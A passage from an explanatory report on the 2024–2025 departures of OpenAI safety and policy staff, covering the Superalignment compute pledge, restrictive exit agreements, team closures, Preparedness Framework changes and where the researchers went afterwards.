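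Five of the sources said the problem grew worse after the board crisis. If they are right, the team suffered because Sutskever had lost his standing at the company. A sixth disagreed and said the problem had existed from the beginning, which would mean OpenAI was already holding back soon after the announcement, while Sutskever was still on the board.

In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Semafor described in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). According to Tech Brew's summary, they reported that the team got only about 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. Old chips do less work in the same time, so even that share may overstate what the team could do with it.

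#### What "20%" could mean

OpenAI had pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate this, and offered several readings. Suppose that the 1–2% is a share of that July 2023 compute. The team's first year then looks very different depending on the reading:

| Reading of the pledge | Due in the first year | How 1–2% compares |
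|---|---|---|
| 20% every year for four years | 20% | 5–10% of what was due |
| 5% a year for four years | 5% | 20–40% of what was due |
| 1–2% a year for three years, then the rest | 1–2% | About what was due |

On the last reading of the pledge, OpenAI was on schedule, and nobody could have shown otherwise before mid-2027. It is also unclear what the 1–2% is a percentage of. If it refers to all the compute OpenAI had at the time, and the company had doubled its compute since July 2023, the team was getting 2–4% of the compute the pledge covered. That would still be well below what the first reading required and a little below what the second required.

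The announcement was unclear about who would get the compute. OpenAI wrote at the top that it was starting a new team and dedicating the 20% "to this effort", which most readers naturally took to mean the team, but it also said it expected many teams to contribute. Even if the effort included other teams, the compute was for aligning superintelligence, not for safety work in general. OpenAI described work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate and additional in the same announcement.

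On July 22, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources "to research on AI safety", and if not, what the real percentage was. Their wording was looser than the original pledge, which covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and was for controlling superintelligence, a much narrower category than AI safety.

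In OpenAI's reply, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote that the company would keep its promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The letter added that the commitment had always been for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. Altman posted much the same on August 1, introducing it with "as we said last july", but OpenAI had not said that in July 2023. If testing ChatGPT's guardrails counts toward the 20%, the company could meet the pledge without doing any research on superintelligence.

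Strong evidence indicates that the team got far less computing power than its members expected. Leike said so publicly, Kahn's sources agreed on it though they differed about when the shortfall began, and no OpenAI executive has publicly offered a different figure. This does not show that OpenAI had broken the literal promise by May 2024, since the promise had three years left to run and did not name the team as the only recipient. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the company had used the pledge to recruit people. He thought the right amount was debatable, but said the reason to promise a fixed share in advance was that a new product would always seem more urgent than long-term research, and this is what then happened.

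### The exit agreements

Most former employees could not safely join these arguments. OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that they earn in stages. Employees normally keep the portion that has "vested", or been earned, when they leave a company, but people who left OpenAI could lose theirs.

A separation letter gave departing OpenAI employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested equity, according to a Vox passage that the blogger Hasnain reproduced. The exit agreement barred them from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that this restriction existed, wrote Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who saw the document and whom Willison quoted. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

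The secrecy rule helped the arrangement last because those who had signed couldn't warn colleagues, and current employees had little reason to ask about it. Kokotajlo refused to sign, which left him free to talk about the terms, but he expected to lose equity worth at least 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement from when he was hired, so he could criticize the company but not reveal everything he knew. Aschenbrenner also turned down an offer, of close to a million dollars. His position was a little different because his first equity was about to vest.

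Vox published its first report on May 17, the day of Leike's thread. Altman wrote that he was "genuinely embarrassed", that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before. Vox then published more documents, which AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) summarized. Kwon's signature was on a separation letter that stated the 60-day condition. Business Insider reported that in April 2023 Altman had signed papers for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity, and that these papers gave the company sweeping power over former employees' equity.

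Gizmodo took these signatures to suggest that Altman did know. Chief executives sign many legal papers without studying every clause, so the signature alone doesn't prove that he knew. Kwon's position is harder to defend, because the letter with his name on it stated the condition plainly.

Altman later said that in May OpenAI had removed the clauses on canceling vested equity and the clauses requiring former employees to keep quiet, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. In July, Kwon told the senators that the company would not enforce old non-disparagement agreements, except where both sides had promised not to criticize each other. The senators had also asked about tender offers, occasional sales in which employees of a private company can sell their shares for cash. An employer could punish its critics by excluding them from these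 sales, without canceling their equity. Kwon repeated that OpenAI had never canceled vested equity but did not answer the question about tender offers.

Because of the agreements, a polite goodbye from before late May 2024 is poor evidence that the person leaving was content. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs, their equity or both. When Kokotajlo and other current and former employees published an open letter in June calling for the right to warn the public, they made few specific charges. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one in the accompanying newspaper article, that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, and Microsoft denied it. The signatories may have said little because of their remaining legal agreements, or because they had little more to reveal.

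### Kokotajlo's count

In August, Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that, by his estimate, only about 16 of the roughly 30 OpenAI employees who had worked on AGI safety remained. About 14 had left, or some 47%.

Goldman named ten of those who had left: Sutskever, Leike, Schulman, Steven Bills, Collin Burns, Yuri Burda, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. Adding Kokotajlo, Saunders, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov makes 14, which matches the number implied. The match may be a coincidence, since Kokotajlo published no list and several names are debatable. Izmailov, for example, had already changed fields. Including Cullen O'Keefe, who also worked on governance and left that spring, would make 15.

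The number is therefore plausible, but it is one former employee's estimate, made four months after he left, of a group he defined himself. It covers people concerned with the long-term risks of AGI and excludes those working on the safety of current models, who were a separate and larger part of OpenAI's safety effort. Because the group is so small, a few judgment calls could change the result substantially. If it had shrunk from 28 to 17, the loss would be 39%, and if from 32 to 15, it would be 53%.

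The figure of 14 also counts only people who left the company, so it doesn't measure how much safety work stopped. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some former Superalignment members had moved to teams where they could do similar projects. Anyone who stayed but switched from AGI safety to product work would not be among the 14.

OpenAI's spokesperson did not offer a different number. The spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

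### Why people left

Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as the company turned toward products, not leaving in an organized walkout, though he acknowledged he could not speak for all of them. The reasons on record point to lost trust more than anything else. Kokotajlo and Saunders both gave it as their reason, and Leike's dispute over core priorities is close to it. Salib, writing in Lawfare, connected these resignations to the board's complaint that it could not trust Altman to be candid about safety.

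Sutskever was less of an exception than his confident farewell made him seem. While still at OpenAI, he compiled memos about Altman that the New Yorker investigation drew on. According to Tech Brew, one of them opens with a list of patterns in Altman's behavior, and the first item is "Lying". The memos are one side's case in a bitter dispute, and the board's investigation cleared Altman, but the memos show that Sutskever's private opinion differed greatly from his public one.

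The board crisis strengthened these doubts, though some predated it. Kokotajlo had already been thinking of leaving, and he said the removal of three safety-minded directors "sort of sealed the deal". He later complained of a growing reluctance inside OpenAI to publish research about the risks of AGI.

A lack of resources explains Leike's departure well but hardly explains Kokotajlo's, since governance research needs few chips. For people on the Superalignment team, the lack of resources is difficult to separate from a loss of trust. A researcher who joined because of the 20% pledge and then had requests refused every few weeks would lose confidence in the company's other promises too. Goldman noted that some prominent AI scientists, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, consider the fear of AGI overblown. On their view, it would be sensible for a company to move chips from work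 on superintelligence to present-day products.

Ordinary turnover surely accounts for some of the departures. People were leaving from all over OpenAI. Peter Deng, its vice president of consumer product, left around the same time as Schulman, and only three of the 11 founders remained, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. But turnover would explain Kokotajlo's figure only if the rest of OpenAI had also lost nearly half its staff in about eight months, and there is no sign that it did. A proper comparison would need departure rates by team, which OpenAI has not published.

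Better offers elsewhere probably made it easier to leave for people who already wanted to. Aschenbrenner told Patel that pay for AI researchers had risen four- or fivefold in a year. Leike and Schulman both joined Anthropic, Sutskever founded a startup, and Aschenbrenner later started a hedge fund, as Fortune (2025) reported. But high pay alone doesn't explain why this group shrank so much, because rivals were also bidding for capabilities researchers, and Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner were willing to give up large sums when they left. Some may have been attracted by a lab with more room for alignment research.

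Schulman's statement is the main evidence against the idea that OpenAI had stopped supporting alignment. When he announced his move in August, he wrote that he wanted to focus more deeply on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that he wasn't leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI. OpenAI had withdrawn its threat to vested equity in May, so that threat can't explain his statement. Schulman may have been tactful toward a company he co-founded, but he may equally have had support that Leike did not. He had been in charge of alignment for less than three months, and under the new arrangement he had no separate team to advocate for.

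## The AGI Readiness team and the Preparedness leadership, July 2024 to April 2025

In October 2024, five months after it disbanded Superalignment, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which mostly gave policy advice. It kept the Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks, but by April 2025 all three executives who had led that team had left that role.

### What the AGI Readiness team did

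Miles Brundage led the team as senior advisor for AGI readiness, advising OpenAI's executives and board. He had worked at the company for over six years, first as a policy researcher and then as head of policy research. In his farewell post, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he asked whether OpenAI was ready to handle increasingly powerful AI and whether the world was ready to manage it, including by regulating OpenAI.

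Alignment researchers can test a method by experiment, and anyone with a suitable model can repeat the test. Policy advisers try to influence decisions, such as whether to release a model or which laws to support. Their advice is much harder to test because nobody sees what would have happened if the executives had decided differently. Its influence also depends on access, since executives are more likely to act on a memo from a colleague they know than on the same memo from a stranger.

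Some of the team's work did become routine at OpenAI. Brundage credited the teams he had led with starting the company's external red teaming, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave, and with driving its first several system cards, which are public reports on a model's risks and test results. OpenAI continued both practices without the team. Its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published in February 2025, listed three system cards from December 2024 and January 2025.

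In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. A policy team would advise on decisions about when a routine applies, such as this one, though nobody can say whether Brundage's team would have given different advice.

The teams' names are easy to confuse. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters in July 2024 that the Preparedness team helped evaluate the AGI readiness of the company's models. The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness* described Brundage's team as developing safeguards, which was closer to Safety Systems' job.

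### Why Brundage left

Brundage announced his departure on October 23, 2024. He said he was leaving because he had no time for research he thought important, and because OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed its output, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in a company and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but the constraints had "become too much" for him.

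Meyer (2024) wrote in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that OpenAI had placed increasingly restrictive limits on what Brundage could say in published research. This claim is slightly stronger than Brundage's post, which leaves open whether the rules had tightened or his ambitions had grown. Daniel Kokotajlo gave Meyer's version some support when he told Goldman that lobbying staff had a growing say over what the company published.

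Brundage also wanted to be independent. He thought people were right to question policy ideas from a company with money at stake, and wrote that industry warnings about the speed of AI progress were often dismissed as hype. Finally, he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. He did not write that the executives and board had stopped listening, though some readers took it that way.

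Meyer suggested that Brundage may also have left because OpenAI had "layered" him, Silicon Valley's term for hiring senior people over an early employee. Brundage's job had once included safety testing methods and current AI policy, but had narrowed to handling future AGI. Meyer thought the loss of Brundage's economics group might have finally prompted him to leave. Meyer acknowledged that he was guessing, and Brundage did not respond to a request for comment.

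In the post's most quoted line, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and he added that the world wasn't ready either. He was answering a question about how OpenAI and the world were doing, although The Decoder presented the line as his reaction to the closure of his team. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time, and he didn't say whether OpenAI or the world was on track, but he thought the remaining gaps were large enough to occupy him for the rest of his career.

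Brundage left on good terms. OpenAI offered his next project funding, free API access to its models, and early access to new ones, and assured him it would not review his work before publication. He had not decided whether to accept, because the support could compromise his independence or the appearance of it. A spokesperson told Meyer that independent research would let Brundage have an impact "on a wider scale".

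Five months later, Brundage publicly disputed OpenAI's account of its history. In 2019 the company had at first withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. In a March 2025 post, it attributed that caution to an old belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap. Brundage, who had taken part in the discussions about GPT-2, replied on X that "none of it" rested on that belief, and that OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared lessons at each one. He worried that the new account made caution look alarmist, and wrote that if he still worked at OpenAI, he would be asking why the post was written that way (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI did not respond to Nolan. Having left, Brundage could object in public, but only after publication, while a policy adviser inside the company might have caught the problem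 in a draft.

### Where the team's work went

OpenAI moved Pamela Mishkin's economic research group under its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and assigned the other AGI Readiness members to different teams. Brundage worked with Josh Achiam to transfer some projects to the Mission Alignment team that Achiam was building. Brundage did not say who had decided to close AGI Readiness, or whether his resignation was the cause.

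The economists probably lost the least, because they stayed together and had a senior executive whose job was economics. The others had to fit their research into teams with different goals. One project was a framework of "levels of AI", which Brundage preferred to treating AGI as a single threshold. He hoped to publish a paper on it with OpenAI, but he was leaving that Friday, and his collaborators would soon have new managers.

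### The resignations that followed

Rosie Campbell left a few weeks later. She had joined in mid-2021 to help set up safety rules for businesses building on OpenAI's models, then moved to policy research and worked closely with Brundage. She had also led the Policy Frontiers team, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. Her research topics included tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents and whether AI systems might be sentient. She called this work "neglected, slightly weird" and was glad that OpenAI had supported it.

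In her farewell message to colleagues, Campbell wrote that after Brundage's departure and the end of the team, she believed she could pursue the mission better from outside OpenAI. She said she "can't see a place for me to continue doing this kind of work internally". OpenAI was hiring rapidly, so she could surely have had another job there, but she could not find a team that wanted her kind of research. A company that reassigns specialists may keep them on the payroll for a while and still lose them, and a count made on the day a team closes would not include these later departures.

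She left partly because of the closure, but also because she was unsettled by changes at the company over the previous year and by "the loss of so many people who shaped our culture". She urged those who stayed to consider that OpenAI's current approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems.

Richard Ngo, a governance researcher who reported to Brundage, resigned about three weeks after him. He wrote that he still had many unanswered questions about the past twelve months, which began with the board's dismissal of Sam Altman, and that these made it harder to trust that his work would benefit the world in the long term. He also told colleagues that he had really enjoyed his time at the company. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* reported that he planned to do mostly independent research.

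Ngo's case is weaker evidence that closing a team causes resignations. Data Center Dynamics quoted him saying there was "no single main driver". He doubted whether anyone at OpenAI could reliably help AGI "go well", and might have left for that reason even if Brundage and the team had stayed.

Lilian Weng, the vice president of research and safety who ran Safety Systems, had announced her resignation the week before Ngo. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst, succeeded her, according to The Next Web. OpenAI could fill Weng's post from within because Safety Systems still existed and had experienced people, but it no longer had an AGI Readiness team for a successor to Brundage to lead. Steven Adler, another safety researcher, also left that winter and became a public critic of the company's safety commitments.

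### Three leaders of Preparedness in nine months

Weng's departure also affected the Preparedness team, which she had helped lead since July. Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor on leave, had set up the team in 2023. In mid-July 2024, OpenAI told staff that it was moving him to a "bigger role within the research organization", working on AI reasoning. A person who saw the announcement told The Information that the new job did not appear nearly as prominent as the old one.

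CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reported that the reassignment came less than a week before Democratic senators wrote to Altman about safety. The letter can't have prompted the reassignment unless OpenAI knew the letter was coming. The company told CNBC that Madry would still work on core AI safety.

Altman announced that Weng and fellow executive Joaquin Quiñonero Candela would take over "as part of unifying our safety work". Kaur and Biswas (2024), citing The Information, reported that Tejal Patwardhan, a researcher, would manage much of the work. Weng already ran Safety Systems, so she had to divide her attention between present products and future dangers. She resigned less than four months later.

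Candela left his Preparedness role in March 2025. About three weeks later, he announced the move on LinkedIn, describing himself as an "intern" on a team that applied AI to healthcare. He had not written code for 11 years and wanted to build things again, a believable reason unrelated to any dispute over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson said he had been closely involved in writing the next version of the company's rules for catastrophic risks and would probably still take some part in the work.

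The spokesperson also said that several teams now shared the preparedness work, and that OpenAI had recently put all its governance under its Safety Advisory Group. Two months earlier, OpenAI had listed "our preparedness team" in its safety commitments update for the Paris AI summit. Both statements may have been true when made, but with no head and its work spread across other teams, the preparedness team already came close to meeting the definition of a dissolution 16 months before the disputed reports that OpenAI had disbanded it. OpenAI later hired a new head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic, according to Techyes' *OpenAI poached its new safety executive from Anthropic*.

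Whoever took over Madry's duties did not necessarily inherit his influence. Madry had founded the team, and The Information called him a onetime ally of Altman. One former senior employee later said, anonymously, that at a certain point Madry was the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". This is one person's opinion, and it is harsh on Weng, who ran a larger organization, but it fits what happened to Superalignment after Ilya Sutskever lost his standing.

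### The committees above the team

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman, three other directors and five of the company's own experts as members (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Three of the experts, Madry, Weng and John Schulman, had left their posts within six months.

In September, after the committee's first review, OpenAI made it an independent board committee that could, along with the full board, delay a release until safety concerns were addressed (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Zico Kolter, who had joined the board in August, became chair, and the other named members were also outside directors. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* that Altman was no longer a member. OpenAI said the committee had already reviewed the safety assessment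 of its new reasoning model, o1.

Altman's removal from the committee was an improvement. But none of the named members now worked on safety at OpenAI, so the committee depended more on what others told it. OpenAI promised briefings from its leaders and regular contact with its safety and security staff. Outside directors can delay a release only if someone alerts them to a problem, and finding such problems was the Preparedness team's job.

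In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had "reorganized research, safety, and policy teams" so they would work more closely together. It did not name the teams. Five weeks later, it closed AGI Readiness. The company had long argued that safety did not belong to one group, writing in May 2024 that this work "has always happened across OpenAI" (OpenAI, 2024).

OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group in December 2023, in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), though some coverage in April 2025 treated the group as new. The company's leaders appoint its members and, under the 2023 rules, could make decisions without it. By April 2025, Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, had chaired the group for about two months. An OpenAI spokesperson said the group's leadership rotates every year to balance continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives".

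### The rules before and after

On April 15, 2025, the day after Candela's LinkedIn post, OpenAI published its new rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework shows how the work had changed on paper since Madry's time.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | The Preparedness team | "Our team", with no name given |
| Regular reports | Monthly, to the advisory group, company leaders and the board | On each covered model before release, to the advisory group |
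| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | OpenAI's leadership |
| Who oversees decisions | The board, which can reverse them | The board's Safety and Security Committee |

The chain of decisions is nearly the same in both versions, with the biggest difference at the lowest level. In the introduction to the 2023 framework, OpenAI listed five key elements, one of which was assigning the "on-the-ground work" to the Preparedness team. In the 2025 introduction, OpenAI described the roles of the advisory group, the company's leaders and the board committee, but did not mention a Preparedness team.

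The timing of reports matters too. A team that must write to the board every month can regularly raise concerns that nobody has asked about, while a report on a particular model comes when colleagues are already waiting to launch it. The difference is one of degree, because OpenAI still planned under the new rules to forecast risks and to start work on safeguards early if a model seemed likely to need them.

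OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, handling it instead through its usage policies and misuse investigations, and made AI self-improvement a separate category. It set firmer requirements for the most dangerous capability level, at which it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

Adler was happy overall to see an update, but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". His example was fine-tuning, or extra training on a narrow subject, which someone might use to make a model better at, say, bioengineering. Comparing the two documents supports him. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. In 2025 it promised to test versions that almost never refuse a request, and mentioned fine-tuning only as an example of what it might do before releasing a model's weights, the numbers that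 would let anyone run and retrain it. In its list of changes, OpenAI described this as more detail about its testing methods.

The changes in leadership don't explain every weakness in testing. Staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024, according to Fortune's sources, whom Meyer cited. Madry was still head of preparedness then, and the team was intact. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. A spokesperson replied that the company's practices were still "really rigorous". OpenAI said in the new framework that it now released models more often and so needed automated tests that could keep pace.

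The new rules let employees check on the process by requesting a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendations, excluding highly sensitive details. One former employee had complained that safety procedures were so "siloed" that it was impossible to tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had followed through, or who was doing the work.

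## Where the people who left OpenAI in 2024 went

At least 20 people known by name left OpenAI's safety and policy staff in 2024 or the following winter. Five of them went first to Anthropic and two to new AI companies. Four began working independently, mostly on policy, and one started a hedge fund. The next jobs of the other eight are harder to establish.

The table lists people roughly in the order they left. "Untraced" means only that this report does not establish what a person did later, and many of these people may well still work on safety. "Disputed" marks jobs at young companies that build AI models, where people can reasonably disagree about whether the work is safety or capabilities.

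| Name | Role at OpenAI | Left | First destination | Latest known position | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Superalignment researcher | Early 2024 | Untraced | Untraced | Unknown |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment researcher | April 2024 | Own hedge fund | Same (2025) | Investment |
| Pavel Izmailov | Superalignment, then reasoning | April 2024 | Anthropic | New York University and Anthropic (February 2026) | Capabilities and alignment |
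| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | April 2024 | Public advocacy | Same (September 2026) | Policy |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Governance researcher | Spring 2024 | Untraced | Untraced | Unknown |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, Superalignment co-leader | May 2024 | Safe Superintelligence (founder) | Same (January 2026) | Disputed |
| Jan Leike | Superalignment co-leader | May 2024 | Anthropic | Same, with own team (2025) | Alignment |
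| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Superalignment researcher | By August 2024 | Anthropic | Same (undated) | Alignment |
| Collin Burns | Superalignment researcher | By August 2024 | Anthropic | Lost a US government post (April 2026) | Unknown |
| Jeffrey Wu | Superalignment researcher | By August 2024 | Untraced | Untraced | Unknown |
| Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato | AGI safety staff | By August 2024 | Untraced | Untraced | Unknown |
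| John Schulman | Co-founder, head of alignment | August 2024 | Anthropic | Thinking Machines (from February 2025) | Disputed |
| Miles Brundage | Head of AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Independent policy research | Same (March 2025) | Policy |
| Lilian Weng | Head of Safety Systems | November 2024 | Thinking Machines | Same (April 2025) | Disputed |
| Richard Ngo | Governance researcher | November 2024 | Independent research (planned) | Untraced | Policy |
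| Rosie Campbell | AGI Readiness | Late 2024 | Untraced | Trial witness (May 2026) | Unknown |
| Steven Adler | Safety researcher | Winter 2024–25 | Independent criticism | Same (April 2025) | Policy |

Some of these entries are better sourced than others. Leike and Izmailov describe their jobs on their own web pages, and Brundage announced his plans himself. The entry for Burns's time at Anthropic relies on a trade publication's report of his LinkedIn profile. Most of the others rely on press accounts. Some of those are more than a year old and may be out of date, since people in this industry can change employers twice in a year.

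### The twelve authors of the weak-to-strong paper

A list built from news stories favors famous people and leaves out everyone who stayed. A fairer test starts with a list that was complete before anyone knew who would leave. The weak-to-strong generalization paper, published in December 2023, provides a good one, with twelve names. Burns and colleagues described it as a joint project of the "Superalignment Generalization team" and marked ten of the twelve as primary authors. The other two were the team's heads, Leike and Sutskever.

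Seven of the twelve had left OpenAI by late August 2024. OpenAI dismissed two of them, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, and the other five resigned.

| | After the first move | At the latest known date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 3 |
| AI startup | 1 | 1 |
| Investment | 1 | 1 |
| Left OpenAI, now untraced | 1 | 2 |
| No departure established | 5 | 5 |

The five with no established departure are Bowen Baker, Leo Gao, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet and Manas Joglekar. None of them is among the people Goldman named as having left by August 2024, or among the 14 names that match Kokotajlo's count of departures. All five were therefore probably still at OpenAI that summer, which would put the share who stayed at 42%. This evidence doesn't show where they worked in 2025 and 2026, and the lack of a farewell post doesn't show that they stayed.

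The authors left at a higher rate than Kokotajlo's group of about 30 AGI safety staff, which lost about 47%. Part of the difference comes from including both heads of the team. Five of the ten primary authors left, or 50%. The two groups also overlap, since half of the 14 likely leavers in Kokotajlo's count co-wrote this paper. If all twelve authors belonged to his group, seven of the other 18 or so people left, or 39%. The numbers are so small that the gap would disappear if two or three people had decided differently.

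Four of the seven people who left in 2024, Leike, Kirchner, Izmailov and Burns, joined Anthropic, and Wu may have too. That is 57% of those who left, or 71% with Wu, and at least a third of the original twelve. Only Sutskever went to an AI startup, and none of the ten primary authors is known to have done so.

Press coverage could give a different impression because the startups attracted well-known people. The three people in the larger table who now work at AI startups are a former chief scientist, another co-founder and a vice president. Investors will give a billion dollars to people with that kind of record. A researcher a few years out of graduate school who wanted to keep studying very large models had fewer options and usually went to Anthropic.

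Anthropic's share shrinks somewhat once later moves are counted. Burns left for the government in April 2026, reducing the number of authors at Anthropic from four to three, and Izmailov now divides his time between Anthropic and a university. Among all 20 named leavers, the number at Anthropic falls from five to three, and the number at AI startups rises from two to three because Schulman moved from Anthropic to a startup.

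### Anthropic

Of the well-known people who left OpenAI in 2024, Leike was the first to choose Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former head of super AI alignment Jan Leike joins Anthropic* described Anthropic as probably OpenAI's strongest competitor outside Google and noted that it began as a breakaway group from OpenAI.

On his homepage in 2025, Leike wrote that his team at Anthropic was studying how to align "an automated alignment researcher", which had been the central goal of Superalignment. He also listed scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization among the team's topics, so he kept most of his research agenda when he changed employers. His present title is less certain, because in September 2026 *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger as Anthropic's alignment science lead.

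Jan Kirchner also continued in alignment. According to a Foresight Institute speaker profile, Kirchner is a researcher at Anthropic who trained in neuroscience and has worked on ways to audit language models for hidden objectives. Kirchner and Leike had both worked on the weak-to-strong paper, so Anthropic gained people who had already worked together.

By his own earlier account, Izmailov worked on Superalignment under Wu, Leike and Sutskever, then moved to an OpenAI group that studied reasoning in language models. He had already agreed to join New York University as an assistant professor in the fall of 2025. He seems to have found work quickly after OpenAI dismissed him for alleged leaking. The Org's *Pavel Izmailov*, a business directory profile, dates his start at Anthropic to May 2024, a month after the report of his dismissal. Such directories often contain mistakes, but if the date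 is roughly right, the accusation did him little harm with OpenAI's main rival.

At Anthropic, Izmailov worked at least partly on capabilities. In *Keynote 6* (2025), his biography for a workshop talk, he mentioned contributing to OpenAI's o1 reasoning models and to Claude 3.7, Anthropic's "reasoning and coding model", and listed alignment among his main interests. He has since joined the faculty of NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, though in February 2026 he still described himself as a researcher at Anthropic too. He is the only one of the 20 known to have taken a university post. Academics can publish and train students, so university posts are one of the better ways for unwritten know-how to reach people outside the companies, although a professor who also works at a lab is presumably bound by its confidentiality rules.

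Burns joined Anthropic later, in December 2024 according to his LinkedIn profile, although Goldman listed him among the people who had left OpenAI by August. His title at Anthropic, member of technical staff, doesn't show whether he worked on alignment, because AI companies give it to nearly everyone who does research or engineering.

Schulman, who had moved to concentrate on alignment, stayed at Anthropic for only about six months.

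In January 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reported that Andrea Vallone had also moved to Anthropic. She had spent three years at OpenAI and founded its Model Policy research team. Her specialty was closer to current products than that of Superalignment's former members, who had gone to Anthropic to research AI that did not exist yet. In her last year at OpenAI, she led research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental illness, a problem that every company with a popular chatbot already had. By then, several families had sued over suicides that followed conversations with chatbots.

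People who join Anthropic do not necessarily work on safety. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Founding Member Andrej Karpathy Takes Role at Anthropic* (2026) reported in May that Karpathy would do research and development to help train new models. Two years earlier, Gizmodo had mentioned him alongside the departed safety researchers because his name was also missing from an early copy of the letter supporting Sam Altman. He had not belonged to any of the closed teams and is not one of the 20. Anyone who tracked the people Gizmodo named would wrongly count him as a safety researcher who had moved to capabilities work.

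People have moved in the other direction as well, as when OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead Preparedness.

### Startups that build their own models

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) within months of leaving OpenAI. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, reported that SSI raised $1 billion in late 2024. As of January 2026, it had released no model and disclosed almost nothing about what it was building. Sutskever had said that SSI might not release a product until it made a fundamental breakthrough in techniques for making powerful AI safer and easier to control. But some listeners took his remarks on a recent podcast as a hint that SSI would release something soon.

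SSI has no product to run, so it can put most of its computing power into research. The Superalignment team did not have this advantage, because research at an established lab competes for chips with products and with the training of the next model. But SSI has much less computing power than the established labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google buy or make so many chips that young companies have trouble getting enough. Sutskever went from a small share of a very large supply to nearly all of a small one, and it is hard to tell from outside which is better for aligning superintelligence.

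Weng and Schulman went to Thinking Machines Lab, the company Mira Murati started after resigning as OpenAI's chief technology officer. Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, reported that Weng joined after leaving OpenAI in November 2024 and that Schulman followed in February 2025. Murati is an unexpected employer for them because she reportedly helped decide whether to grant Superalignment's requests for computing power.

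Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in July 2025, at a valuation of about $12 billion. By the following January, its only product was Tinker, a tool that helps researchers and developers fine-tune openly available models. It had also published research on training language models more efficiently.

In January 2026 three members of Thinking Machines' founding team, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI, and reports of further departures followed within days. One former OpenAI researcher in contact with the staff thought the reasons had "more to do with money than otherwise". SSI had already lost a co-founder, Daniel Gross, to Meta. Kahn and Goldman did not include Weng or Schulman among the departures they described, so both were probably still at Thinking Machines then. But researchers who join a startup may not stay there. The large companies can offer very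 high pay in cash or in shares that are easy to sell, while a startup mostly offers shares that may one day be worth a lot.

### Policy, criticism and investment

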